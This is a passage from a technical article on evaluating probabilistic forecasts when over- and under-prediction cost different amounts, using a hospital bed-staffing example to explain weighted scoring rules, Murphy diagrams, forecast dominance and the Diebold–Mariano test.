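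The weighted interval score (WIS) does the same with a limited number of quantiles. Bracher and colleagues show that it equals twice the pinball loss, averaged over all reported levels. With the Forecast Hub's 23 levels, it comes very close to CRPS but puts slightly more emphasis on the extremes. Gerding and colleagues point out that the usual weights were chosen to approximate CRPS and were not based on a public health decision.

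Equal weights are a reasonable choice for an agency that publishes forecasts for thousands of people it knows nothing about, but a poor one for a hospital that knows its own costs. Bracher and colleagues split the WIS into the width of the intervals, the penalty for over-prediction and the penalty for under-prediction. A hospital that can only get published WIS figures should look first at the under-prediction penalty, which can differ a lot between two forecasters with the same WIS.

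### Two ways to change the weights

An analyst can attach weights to quantile levels or to outcome values:

- quantile-weighted CRPS = 2 ∫₀¹ (pinball loss at level τ) × v(τ) dτ;
- threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ (F(u) − 1(y ≤ u))² × w(u) du.

Quantile weights determine which direction of error matters more, since high quantile levels suit users for whom under-prediction is worse. Threshold weights determine which range of outcomes matters. Both scores are proper for any nonnegative weights. Quantile weights preserve propriety because the forecaster minimizes each expected pinball loss by reporting the true quantile at that level, whatever its weight.

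A small example shows the effect of weighting the upper quantiles. Two forecasters each give the same three quantiles on four days, and the hospital needs 85, 95, 110 and 130 beds. The upper-tail weights are τ², which is 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64 for the 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 quantiles.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 quantiles | 85, 100, 110 | 100, 110, 125 |
| Average pinball loss at 0.2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
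| Average pinball loss at 0.5 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Average pinball loss at 0.8 | 6.00 | 5.25 |
| WIS (equal weights) | 11.67 | 12.50 |
| WIS with weights τ² | 3.92 | 3.65 |
| Hospital's average cost at 4 to 1 | 30.00 | 26.25 |

Forecaster A has the better WIS because of the 0.2 quantile, which the hospital never uses. Weighting the levels by τ² reverses the ranking, which then matches the hospital's costs. The weighted score still averages over many users. In the continuous version, about 49 percent of the weight falls on levels above 0.8, compared with 20 percent under CRPS. A hospital that is sure of its cost ratio should use only the pinball loss at the corresponding quantile level.

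Threshold weights instead focus the score on a chosen range of outcomes. Suppose the hospital can easily staff up to 120 beds from its own roster and cares only about how well forecasts describe the days above that. It can set w to 1 above 120 and 0 below. In practice, it can do this by replacing every forecast and observed value below 120 with 120, then calculating the ordinary CRPS.

This weight depends only on the threshold u, which the hospital fixes in advance. If the hospital instead scored only the days when it needed more than 120 beds, forecasters could improve their scores by always predicting a crisis. The earlier warning about weights that depend on the outcome therefore applies to distributions too.

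Threshold weights don't make one direction of error worse than the other. If the true chance of needing more than 130 beds is 0.2, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.3 receive the same average penalty, whatever weight the hospital gives to 130. A hospital with a 4-to-1 ratio that cares mostly about busy days therefore needs both kinds of weight.

*Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, by Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, lists common choices. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point, and x is the outcome on a standardized scale, which for the hospital is (beds − 100)/20.

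| Emphasis | Weight on outcome value | Weight on quantile level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Centre | φ(x) | τ(1 − τ) |
| Both tails | 1 − φ(x)/φ(0) | (2τ − 1)² |
| Upper tail | Φ(x) | τ² |
| Lower tail | 1 − Φ(x) | (1 − τ)² |

### One number for the asymmetry

Iacopini and his coauthors also propose a score with a single asymmetry level, c, between 0 and 1. It builds on *Evaluating Probabilities*, a 1994 paper by Winkler on forecasts of yes-or-no events such as rain. Under the usual scores, a well-calibrated forecaster does worst on average when the probability is one half. Winkler moved that low point to c, which the user chooses. In the quadratic version, a forecaster who always forecasts c scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

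The asymmetric continuous probability score, or ACPS, applies Winkler's rule to the event "the outcome is at most u" and adds up the results over every u:

ACPS(P, y; c) = ∫ (c² − P(u)²) k(u) du for u below y, plus ∫ ((1 − c)² − (1 − P(u))²) k(u) du for u above y,

where P(u) is the forecast probability of an outcome of at most u, and k(u) is 1/(1 − c)² where P(u) is above c and 1/c² elsewhere. Higher is better here, unlike in every other score so far. Far from the outcome on either side the integrand approaches 1, so the integral over the whole line is infinite. An analyst has to cut it off at two fixed limits and use the same limits for every forecast.

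The distance between the two limits, minus the ACPS, is a quantile-weighted CRPS with weight 1/c² on levels below c and 1/(1 − c)² on levels above it. At c = 0.5 this is four times the ordinary CRPS, so the two rank forecasts identically. At c = 0.8 each level above 0.8 gets 16 times the weight of each level below it, and half of the total weight falls on users with a penalty ratio above 7 to 1. A hospital with a 4-to-1 ratio, for which τ is 0.8, therefore shouldn't simply set c to 0.8 as well. Iacopini and his coauthors introduce the score because they regard both weighted versions of CRPS as symmetric. The threshold-weighted version is symmetric, but the quantile-weighted version can already express the same asymmetric preference.

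In one of their tests, the outcomes are normal with mean 2 and variance 4. The four forecasts are also normal, but none matches that distribution. CRPS ranks the forecast with mean 3 and variance 1 first. The ACPS with c = 0.05, which penalizes over-prediction heavily, ranks that forecast last and the one with mean 0 and variance 1 first.

Another test with normal forecasts adds threshold weights for the lower tail, with outcomes of mean 1 and variance 4. The weighted CRPS ranks the forecast with mean 0 first, but the published ranking for the weighted ACPS puts the forecast with mean 3 first at c = 0.275 and at every higher level tested. At c = 0.5 the two weighted scores are the same apart from a constant, so they must rank the forecasts the same way. Direct calculation gives the forecast with mean 0 an expected weighted CRPS about 0.04 above that of a perfect forecast, compared with about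 0.12 for the one with mean 3. Lower values of c favour low forecasts even more, so any switch to the forecast with mean 3 should come above 0.5. The crossover at 0.275 is probably a numerical error.

### Asymmetries that nobody chose

Scores that weren't designed to be asymmetric can still penalize opposite errors differently. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, compared how CRPS and the logarithmic score treat forecasts whose spread is wrong by some factor. The logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f(y) is the forecast density at the actual outcome.

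CRPS penalizes a spread that is too wide more than one that is too narrow by the same factor. The expected excess CRPS of a forecast F when the truth is G is ∫ (F(u) − G(u))² du. This doesn't change if F and G swap places, and it doubles if both distributions become twice as wide. Forecasting twice the true spread therefore gives exactly twice the expected excess CRPS of forecasting half of it. For normal distributions and several other common families, the log score instead penalizes a spread that is too narrow more. The direction depends on the family, and for the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution the log score penalizes the two errors equally.

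The table below gives the excess over a perfect forecast for the hospital, whose true standard deviation is 20 beds. The last two columns give the extra cost of staffing to the forecast's own best quantile, where an idle bed costs 1.

| Forecast standard deviation | Extra log score | Extra CRPS | Extra cost at 4 to 1 | Extra cost at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (half the truth) | 0.81 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 91 |
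| 40 (twice the truth) | 0.32 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 40 |

At 4 to 1, the hospital loses more from the wide forecast because it staffs nearly 134 beds, and CRPS also ranks that forecast worse. At 99 to 1, it loses more from the narrow forecast, which the log score ranks worse. The two forecasts cost the hospital the same at about 24 to 1. Neither score is right for every user, and an analyst who picks one out of habit unknowingly makes a choice about costs.

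When a distribution is skewed, the log score can also penalize over- and under-prediction differently. Forecasts of Covid-19 deaths have a long right tail, and in Forecast Hub data Buchweitz and colleagues found that the log score was lower (better) for forecasts shifted down than for forecasts shifted up by the same amount. This makes it a poor fit for anyone more concerned about under-prediction.

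These asymmetries changed the rankings when Buchweitz and colleagues used both scores to compare ten leading forecasters of weekly Covid-19 deaths in US states between April 2020 and March 2023. The four with the widest distributions ranked an average of 2 places higher under the log score than under CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places lower. CovidComplete, one of the narrowest four, was sixth under the log score and second under CRPS. The Hub's combined forecast came first under both.

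They found the same pattern in the M5 Uncertainty Competition, in which teams forecast nine quantiles of retail sales. In both cases they had to turn the reported quantiles into densities to calculate the log score, so part of the movement may come from how they filled in the tails.

The asymmetry also affects what forecasters should report when conditions may have changed. Suppose a forecaster's records show a standard deviation of 20, but she thinks it will be either 10 or 40 with equal probability. If she has to submit a bell curve, the best standard deviation is about 23 under CRPS and 29 under the log score. Because both scores are proper, she could expect a better score by reporting a mixture of the two possibilities, but few forecasters know what mixture to report.

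The log score also ignores how far a forecast was from the outcome, which matters for staffing. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of bed need with 0.95 quantiles of 118 and 128, on a day when the need turns out to be 190. The log score is better for the lower forecast because its wider spread gave slightly more probability to exactly 190. WIS is better for the higher one, 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles were closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 0.95 quantile would have had ten more beds with the higher forecast.

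A user can train a model on a different score from the one used to evaluate it. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, retrained a large pre-trained model for data tables on a family of scores that includes CRPS. Each score raises distances to a power β, which is 1 for CRPS. The version trained with β = 0.5 was among the best whichever β they used for evaluation, and versions trained with a larger β often weren't the best on their own score. They didn't establish why. Their result suggests tuning the training score as a setting while choosing the evaluation score to match the decision and keeping it fixed.

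### Scoring only the upper tail

Planning for asylum seekers involves unequal penalties much like the hospital's. A forecast that is too low can leave people without shelter, while one that is too high leaves some beds empty for a while. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (Zens and Bijak, 2026) forecasts monthly applications in the 27 EU countries. Alongside the log score and CRPS, it uses the pinball loss at 0.95 and an upper-tail score that adds up the pinball loss over all levels from 0.90 to 0.999. The upper-tail score represents users for whom under-predicting by one application is 9 to 999 times as bad as over-predicting by one.

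The study compared 57 models over 100 forecast months. The benchmark, which is the simplest model, treats each country separately and assumes that uncertainty is constant. The others let uncertainty vary over time, allow for extreme shocks, or include shocks that several countries share. One month ahead, the best model for each country reduced CRPS by about 10 percent on average compared with the benchmark, the pinball loss at 0.95 by about 25 percent, and the upper-tail score by about 23 percent. The more elaborate models were mainly better at describing surges, an improvement that CRPS mostly hides because it averages over the whole distribution.

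The best model also depended on the score. For Hungary, the best model had no shared shocks under CRPS but five sources of them under the upper-tail score. Zens and Bijak conclude that a single model chosen centrally for the whole EU could be wrong for some national planners.

The size of the gains is less certain than the pattern. Zens and Bijak picked each winner on the same 100 months that they used to measure its gain, which inflates all of the gains. The inflation is probably worse for the tail scores, because only about five outcomes in 100 should exceed the 0.95 quantile, and only one in about 83 years of monthly data should exceed the 0.999 quantile. With 100 months of data, it is hardly possible to distinguish a good forecast of the 0.999 quantile from one that is absurdly high.

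### Learning the weights from results

Some organizations know how well past decisions turned out but can't write down a loss function, or would need hours of computing to find the best action for each forecast. For these cases, Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, train a neural network to find a score that tracks those results. The network learns a non-decreasing function, applies it to both the forecast and the outcome, and calculates CRPS on the new scale, which is equivalent to learning threshold weights. A final step can only multiply the score by a positive number and add a constant. They prove that these restrictions keep the score proper, so forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by reporting a distribution they don't believe.

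When they generated the results from known weights, the network recovered the weights almost perfectly. They then tested it on a distribution centre that buys tuna each month before it knows the demand. They measured how closely each score's ranking agreed with the ranking by profit, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Across two test sets, tau averaged 0.15 for CRPS and 0.73 for the learned score. On one of the sets, CRPS did worse than chance, at −0.22.

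The tuna problem can be solved without a neural network because it is a newsvendor problem with known prices. The best purchase each month is the demand quantile at the level equal to the profit margin divided by the sum of the selling price and the storage cost, so a buyer could score forecasts by the pinball loss at that level. Threshold weights can't reproduce a pinball loss because they don't distinguish over-prediction from under-prediction, which may be one reason the agreement was only 0.73. The neural-network method is more promising for decisions with no such formula, if there are enough past results to learn from and conditions haven't changed since.

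### When nobody knows the decision

Developers of general-purpose forecasting models usually don't know what users will do with the output. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) propose that developers specify a family of decisions, such as yes-or-no choices with different costs, and a prior that weights each cost by how likely it is. The measure is then the average loss over the family, weighted by the prior, when each user takes the best action under the forecast. It applies the three-step recipe to every user and is proper for the same reason.

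The same idea can be applied in reverse to find which users a standard measure represents. For yes-or-no decisions, let a be the penalty for a false alarm as a share of the combined penalties for a false alarm and a miss. The Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1, weights all values of a equally. The log score uses the weight 1/(a(1 − a)), which grows without limit as the penalty share for either mistake approaches zero. Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, puts all its weight on a = 0.5, where the two mistakes are equally bad. Schneider and colleagues call all three of these weightings, or priors, pathological. That seems harsh for the Brier score, since equal weights are a natural starting point for someone who knows nothing about the users.

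The hospital can use the same method if it is unsure of its cost ratio. Suppose it considers ratios of 2, 4 and 8 to 1 equally likely and sets the cost of an idle bed at 1. A ratio of r to 1 makes the cost r + 1 times the pinball loss, so the hospital should add up the pinball losses at the 0.67, 0.8 and 0.89 levels with weights 3, 5 and 9. These weights come from a stated belief about costs, which colleagues can question more easily than a weight of τ².

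Schneider and colleagues tested ten models on each of several data sets. Their measures ranked the models much as the matching decisions did. This was expected, because they built the measures from those decisions. A case study of a wind farm operator was a harder test. The operator sells electricity a day ahead and pays a penalty if production differs from the bid, so it bids only when the forecast is certain enough. The median agreement with the operator's earnings, again measured by Kendall's tau, was −0.16 for the log score, 0.09 for squared error and 0.16 for two of the new measures.

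The best result, 0.16, is weak, and the agreement for these two measures ranged from below −0.1 to about 0.4 across resampled data. The operator's earnings depended on market prices that varied from bid to bid, but the measures did not include these prices. An operator with a record of past prices could run the bidding rule on each model's forecasts and compare the earnings directly.

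## When a different penalty changes which model ranks first

Changing the penalty can change which of two forecasting models ranks first. Sometimes this happens because one model's forecasts are too high or too low for the new penalty, and shifting them up or down fixes the problem. In other cases the models use different information, and each is better for different users no matter how an analyst adjusts the forecasts.

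### Reversals caused by bias

Suppose one model forecasts 100 beds every day and another forecasts 115. The need is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, as before.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Cost at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 16.0 | 39.9 |
| Always 115 | 20.2 | 28.1 |
| Best constant forecast | 16.0 (100 beds) | 28.0 (116.8 beds) |

The model that forecasts 100 beds has the lower absolute error, but it does much worse than its rival when a missing bed is penalized four times as heavily as an idle one. The ranking changes once that ratio reaches about 1.8. Neither model uses any information about a particular day. The first forecasts the median of demand, and the rival forecasts a number close to the 0.8 quantile. If the hospital adds 16.8 beds to the first model's forecasts, their penalty at 4 to 1 falls to 28.0, slightly below the rival's 28.1.

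Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, use a decomposition that separates this kind of error from a lack of information:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

- Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast.
- Discrimination is the improvement that the model's information makes possible, once someone has corrected its forecasts.
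- Miscalibration is the penalty for leaving the forecasts uncorrected.

They work with scores that are consistent for the mean, but cite a proof that every consistent score can be split into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Under the 4-to-1 penalty, uncertainty is 28.0 for both bed models, and discrimination is zero because a constant forecast can't distinguish a busy day from a quiet one. Miscalibration is 11.9 for the model that forecasts 100 and 0.1 for the one that forecasts 115. Under absolute error, miscalibration is 0 for the first model and 4.3 for the second.

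An analyst can therefore diagnose a reversal by correcting both models and scoring them again. For quantile forecasts, the simplest correction is to add a margin estimated from past errors. For means and probabilities, the analyst replaces each forecast with the average outcome when the model gave that forecast. Few forecasts repeat exactly, so Delong and Wüthrich use isotonic regression, which estimates these averages by assuming that they rise with the forecast. The analyst should estimate either correction on data not used for scoring.

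### Reversals caused by different information

Two models might forecast a yes-or-no event, such as the hospital needing its overflow ward. Each day is one of four equally likely kinds. Model A can't tell the last two kinds apart, and model B can't tell the first two apart.

| Kind of day | True probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
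| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

Both models are calibrated. When A says 0.8, for example, the event happens 80 percent of the time, the average of 60 and 100.

The expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast p is p(1 − p). Its average over the four kinds of day is 0.120 for A and 0.105 for B, so B ranks first. In the decomposition, uncertainty is 0.2475 for both, and discrimination is 0.1275 for A and 0.1425 for B.

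Two users who can protect themselves at cost C against a loss L get different answers:

- If C/L is 0.05, the user should act whenever the forecast is above 0.05. A user of A acts on three kinds of day out of four and pays 0.0375L on average. A user of B acts every day, including the quarter of days when the event can't happen, and pays 0.05L.
- If C/L is 0.7, a user of A acts on both of the last two kinds of day and pays (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.7)L/4 = 0.40L. A user of B acts only when the event is certain and pays (0 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.7)L/4 = 0.375L.

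Recalibration can't help the losing model because its probabilities are already right on average. Someone who needs to know which days are completely safe can't find out from B.

Bias can also make a model with better information rank lower. If model B forecast 0.3 instead of 0.1 on the first two kinds of day, its Brier score would rise to 0.125 and it would rank behind A. Recalibrating B would bring its score back to 0.105 and put it ahead again.

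The same thing happens with numbers of beds. Suppose the hospital's ordinary need is 100 or 120 beds with equal probability, and an unrelated surge adds 40 on one day in ten. The routine model predicts the ordinary need exactly but can't predict surges. The surge model predicts surges exactly but can't predict whether the ordinary need is 100 or 120. Each model gives the correct median, or the correct 0.8 quantile, given its information.

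| Model | Mean absolute error | Cost at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 4 | 16 |
| Surge | 10 | 10 |

The routine model is exactly right on 90 percent of days and has a much lower absolute error than the surge model. On the other days it leaves the hospital 40 beds short, so the surge model has the lower total penalty whenever the penalty for a missing bed is more than 2.5 times the penalty for an idle one.

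When models complement each other like this, choosing only one discards information. Someone with both the routine and the surge forecast knows the exact need every day. In the yes-or-no example, the two forecasts together identify all four kinds of day, and someone using both does as well as the better model at every cost–loss ratio.

### One score for each decision threshold

A user who has settled on a quantity to forecast still has to choose among infinitely many scores that are consistent for it. Ehm and colleagues show that these scores are all made from the same parts. For the τ quantile, each part is an elementary score for one decision threshold θ:

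S_θ(x, y) = τ if x ≤ θ < y; 1 − τ if y ≤ θ < x; and 0 otherwise.

Apart from technical exceptions, every consistent score for the τ quantile is a weighted mix of these:

S(x, y) = ∫ S_θ(x, y) h(θ) dθ,

where h(θ) is a weight that is never negative. In the most general version, the weight can also be concentrated on single thresholds.

In the hospital example, each threshold represents the decision whether to staff one more bed. The pinball loss weights all thresholds equally, but the version with g(x) = log x gives threshold θ the weight 1/θ, so a wrong decision about the 50th bed counts twice as much as one about the 100th.

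The elementary score for the mean is |y − θ| when θ lies between the forecast and the outcome, and zero otherwise. Eve, the investor in the start-up, would lose this amount by choosing wrongly at price θ if she paid no tax. The elementary score for expectiles multiplies it by τ or 1 − τ, depending on the direction of the error. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while QLIKE, the volatility score, weights them by 1/θ², so a threshold of 50 gets four times the weight of a threshold of 100. Taggart proves a corresponding result for Huber loss, whose elementary scores apply to investors whose profits and losses are capped.

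For a yes-or-no event, the threshold θ is the cost–loss ratio. The elementary score gives a penalty of θ for an unnecessary precaution and 1 − θ for a missed event. These penalties equal the user's loss compared with someone who knows the outcome in advance.

Choosing a consistent score therefore means choosing which decisions count most. Some popular measures, such as the Gini index that insurers often use to compare pricing models, don't make this choice consistently. The Gini index measures how unequal a model's predictions are. For yes-or-no events it corresponds to the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well forecasts separate events from non-events. Delong and Wüthrich prove that the Gini index weights thresholds according to the model's own predictions, so the weights differ between models. In one of their examples, a calibrated model with a discrimination of 335 under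 squared error has a lower Gini index than one with a discrimination of 43 (0.21 against 0.26).

### Drawing and reading a Murphy diagram

Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting the elementary scores instead of committing to one set of weights. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after the weather researcher who distinguished forecast quality from value and who drew similar charts in 1977. To draw one:

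1. Choose the quantity, such as the 0.8 quantile, and its elementary score.
2. For each threshold, calculate each model's average elementary score over all the cases.
3. Plot the averages against the threshold, with one curve for each model.
4. Add a second plot of the difference between the curves, since small gaps are hard to see in the first.

For quantiles, the curves change only at thresholds equal to a forecast or outcome, so a computer needs to check only those thresholds. For means, the curves are made of straight segments and can jump at the forecasts, so the computer also has to check just below each forecast.

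For models A and B, the curves pass through these points. The scores are per unit of L.

| Threshold (C/L) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 0.4 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.7 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| 0.8 | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.020 |

The better model for a given reader is the one with the lower curve at that reader's threshold. Model A is better below 0.2, the models are equally good from 0.2 to 0.6, and B is better above 0.6. The area under each curve is half the model's Brier score, and the area between the curves is four times as large above 0.6 as below 0.2, so B has the lower Brier score. A score that gave each threshold below 0.2 more than four times the weight of each threshold above 0.6 would rank A first.

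For the routine and surge models, the table gives the average daily cost of wrong decisions about each bed, with the same 4-to-1 costs.

| Beds | Routine model | Surge model |
|---|---|---|
| 101 to 120 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 121 to 140 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 141 to 160 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Multiplying each row by 20 beds and adding the results gives the total costs of 16 for the routine model and 10 for the surge model. The surge model has the lower total, but the routine model is better for the first 20 beds. If the hospital used the forecast only to staff those beds and always borrowed the rest from a neighbour, the routine model would cost it 4 a day and the surge model 9.

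Curves often cross in real data too. Ehm and colleagues compared US inflation forecasts over 129 quarters from a survey of professional forecasters and the University of Michigan's survey of consumers. The professionals were better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, perhaps because consumers better predicted a run of high inflation up to 1992. The uncertainty bands around the difference included zero at every threshold, so the crossing could also be chance. For recession probabilities, the professionals had a lower curve than a simple model based on interest rates at every threshold.

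In a simulation in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), neither the ideal system nor one that forecasts too low ever gives a probability above 0.5. Their curves are therefore identical above that threshold, and a score that considers only thresholds above 0.5 ranks them equally. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) compares solar flare forecasts and finds one pair of systems, ASSA and MCSTAT, whose order depends on how the score weights the thresholds.

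### When one forecast dominates another

One forecast dominates another if it does at least as well on every score that is consistent for the quantity being forecast. All of these scores are mixes of elementary scores, so the first forecast dominates exactly when its elementary score curve is never higher than the other's. Users can then choose the dominant forecast without calculating anything, whatever weights they give the thresholds.

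The two constant bed forecasts switch rank because one forecast dominates another only for a particular quantity, such as the median or the 0.8 quantile. The forecasts lead to different decisions only at thresholds between 100 and 115. Need is more likely to be below each of these thresholds than above it, so if the two errors are equally bad, 100 is better at every threshold and dominates as a forecast of the median. If a shortage is four times as bad as a surplus, 115 is better at every threshold and dominates as a forecast of the 0.8 quantile, because the probability that need exceeds each threshold is still above 0.2.

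Ehm and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two forecasts are on the same side of the true quantile, the closer one is at least as good on every consistent score. If they are on opposite sides, which one is better depends on how the score weights different thresholds. For example, when the 0.8 quantile is 116.8, a forecast of 115 has an expected penalty of 28.1 and a forecast of 120 has one of 28.3. But 120 is better at thresholds between 115 and 116.8, so a score with enough weight there would rank 120 ahead of 115.

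Dominance is uncommon in practice. Ehm and colleagues examined ten artificial forecasters, modelled on participants in a web survey, who each gave probabilities for 21 world events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) calls dominance a "rare situation", and Delong and Wüthrich don't expect it in most applications either. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017), which extends the method to expected shortfall, adds that a decision maker can be unable to pick a best forecast when the curves cross. This matters less to someone who knows which thresholds are relevant.

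Krüger and Ziegel (2018) show in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* that one calibrated forecast of a mean or a probability dominates another if and only if it is larger in convex order. This means that the average of φ(forecast) is at least as high for every convex function φ. Roughly, the dominant model's forecasts are more spread out in both directions. The extra spread reflects extra information, since a calibrated forecaster who knows nothing always forecasts the overall average. Model B's forecasts have the larger variance, but A's reach down to 0 and B's only to 0.1, so neither is larger in convex order.

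### Patton's conditions

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, sets out three conditions that together guarantee agreement among all the scores that are consistent for the same quantity:

- **Nested information.** One forecaster has all the information that the other has, plus something that changes the best forecast.
- **No estimation error.** The forecasters know the parameters of their models exactly and don't have to estimate them from limited data.
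- **Correct models.** Each model gives the true value of the requested quantity for the information it uses.

If all three conditions hold and there are enough cases, squared error ranks mean forecasts in the same order as QLIKE and every other consistent score. Likewise, pinball loss ranks forecasts of a quantile in the same order as every other score consistent for that quantile. If the outcomes are also symmetrically distributed, squared error and absolute error give the same ranking.

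For forecasts of whole distributions, the conditions guarantee that a better-informed forecaster does at least as well under every proper score. These scores include the pinball loss at every quantile level, so the guarantee holds at every cost ratio. Holzmann and Eulert proved a general version of this result in *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014).

Patton then violates each condition separately. He compares mean forecasts on a family of scores that weight threshold θ by e^(aθ). The score is squared error when a is 0, emphasizes high thresholds when a is positive, and emphasizes low thresholds when a is negative.

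| Broken condition | Forecasts compared | Better near a = 0 | Better further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct models | Latest value; average of the last two | Latest value | Average of two |
| No estimation error | Models with two and five past values, each fitted to 36 observations | Five values | Two values, beyond about 0.4 in either direction |
| Nested information | One forecaster sees a frequent small signal; the other sees a rare crisis signal | Crisis forecaster, narrowly | Small-signal forecaster if a is clearly positive; crisis forecaster if a is negative |

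The last row works like the routine and surge models. The small signal moves the outcome by 1 in either direction, and the crisis signal lowers it by 5 one time in twenty. The crisis forecaster's expected squared error is 2.00, and the small-signal forecaster's is 2.19. Crises are low outcomes, so giving more weight to high thresholds favours the small-signal forecaster.

Rankings of quantile forecasts are equally sensitive to the penalty. In a simulation of daily stock returns, one forecaster knows how the average return changes and the other knows how the volatility changes. At the 0.05 quantile, the volatility forecaster ranks first under every score Patton tried. At the 0.25 quantile, the two are almost tied under the pinball loss, and a small change from its weights can reverse the ranking. So the value of a piece of information depends on the cost ratio, and knowing the volatility matters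 more to someone worried about the worst days.

Patton also compared one-year forecasts of US inflation from 1982 to 2016. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts were more accurate than those from a survey of professional forecasters, which were slightly more accurate than those from the Michigan survey of consumers. The consumers ranked above the professionals once a exceeded about 0.5. At that value, a decision that depends on whether inflation will exceed 6 percent counts 7.4 times as much as one that depends on whether it will exceed 2 percent. The professionals ranked above the staff when a fell below about −0.2. With at most 136 quarters of data, none of the differences was statistically significant.

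He concludes that whoever asks for forecasts should announce the exact score, not just the quantity to be forecast. Ehm and colleagues agree for cases where forecasters are paid or ranked. But they point out that a national weather service has too many users to announce one exact score, and that other users keep their costs confidential or don't know them. They recommend the Murphy diagram for those cases.

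Forecasts of shares that add up to one, such as the split of patients among three wards, can be an exception. According to *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026), all consistent scores rank any two such forecasts the same way if the forecast target is a particular average that treats the possible splits as points on a curved surface. If the target is the ordinary average of the shares, the ranking again depends on the score.

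### When the choice of score will not matter

Patton's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Krüger and Ziegel show several less demanding ways for one mean forecast to dominate another:

- Both forecasts are calibrated and normally distributed, and one varies more. The information doesn't have to be nested.
- Both use the same information but add random noise to the best forecast, for example because they estimate their parameters from limited data. The less noisy forecast dominates if the noise is symmetric around zero and unrelated to the outcome's own randomness.
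- The forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal, and one forecast varies less than the other but moves more closely with the outcome. Neither has to be calibrated.

They illustrate the role of calibration with forecasts of the volatility of the Dow Jones share index over 3,580 days. One forecast used the VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from option prices, and the other used the size of recent price changes. Both appeared to be calibrated. The VIX forecast explained 64 percent of the variation in volatility, and the other explained 48 percent. A test gave no evidence against the hypothesis that the VIX forecast dominates the other, and clear evidence against the reverse, so an analyst could have used any consistent score for the mean without changing which forecast ranked first.

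Krüger and Ziegel also compared professional forecasts of US inflation at five horizons with two simple rules, repeating the latest value and averaging the last four. In six of the ten comparisons, the estimates met Krüger and Ziegel's conditions for the professionals to dominate. The professionals' advantage was large in some of these, such as the current quarter, where their mean squared error was 0.67, compared with 1.41 for repeating the latest value.

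These results cover different scores for the mean. A change in the cost ratio won't change which model ranks first if the two models' errors have the same shape and differ only in spread. After each model gets its best constant shift, the one with the smaller spread has the lower cost at every ratio, because cost is proportional to spread, as in the formula for normal forecasts. An analyst can check this condition by dividing each model's past errors by their standard deviation and plotting both sets. If the plots look alike, choosing the model by absolute error and then shifting it to the 0.8 quantile picks the same model as comparing the shifted models at 4 to 1. The routine and surge models fail this check, because one is nearly always right but sometimes 40 beds short, while the other is usually off by a moderate amount.

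Even if the ranking reverses, it may do so outside the range of costs that the user considers possible. A user with a cost–loss ratio between 0.2 and 0.6 does equally well with model A or model B. A hospital that puts its ratio between 3 and 8 to 1 can choose the surge model without settling on an exact number, because the ranking reverses at 2.5 to 1. If it can't rule out 2 to 1, it needs a better estimate of its costs to choose.

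## Testing the difference between models and reporting it

Even a hospital that knows the costs of over- and under-prediction has to compare models on limited past data, and a few unusually busy days can make the worse model look better. Before switching models, it should check whether the difference in cost is larger than chance would explain.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The usual check is a test from Diebold and Mariano's *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1994). It works with any loss, including the pinball loss, because it needs only the daily difference in cost between two models:

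1. For each of T days, subtract one model's cost from the other's.
2. Take the average of these differences, d̄.
3. Estimate their variance, V, allowing for links between neighbouring days.
4. Calculate DM = d̄ / √(V/T).

If the models are equally good and the record is long, DM roughly follows a standard bell curve, so it falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance only about one time in twenty. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) lists the main assumptions: the differences have the same statistical properties throughout the record, and the correlations between them fade quickly over time. A hospital doubling in size halfway through the record would violate the first assumption.

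The links in step 3 arise when forecasts overlap in time. Suppose the hospital issues tomorrow's forecast each morning, before it knows how many beds it will need today. A surge that starts today then spoils both today's forecast and tomorrow's, so 12 days hold less information than 12 unrelated days would. The variance has to include the covariances between nearby differences:

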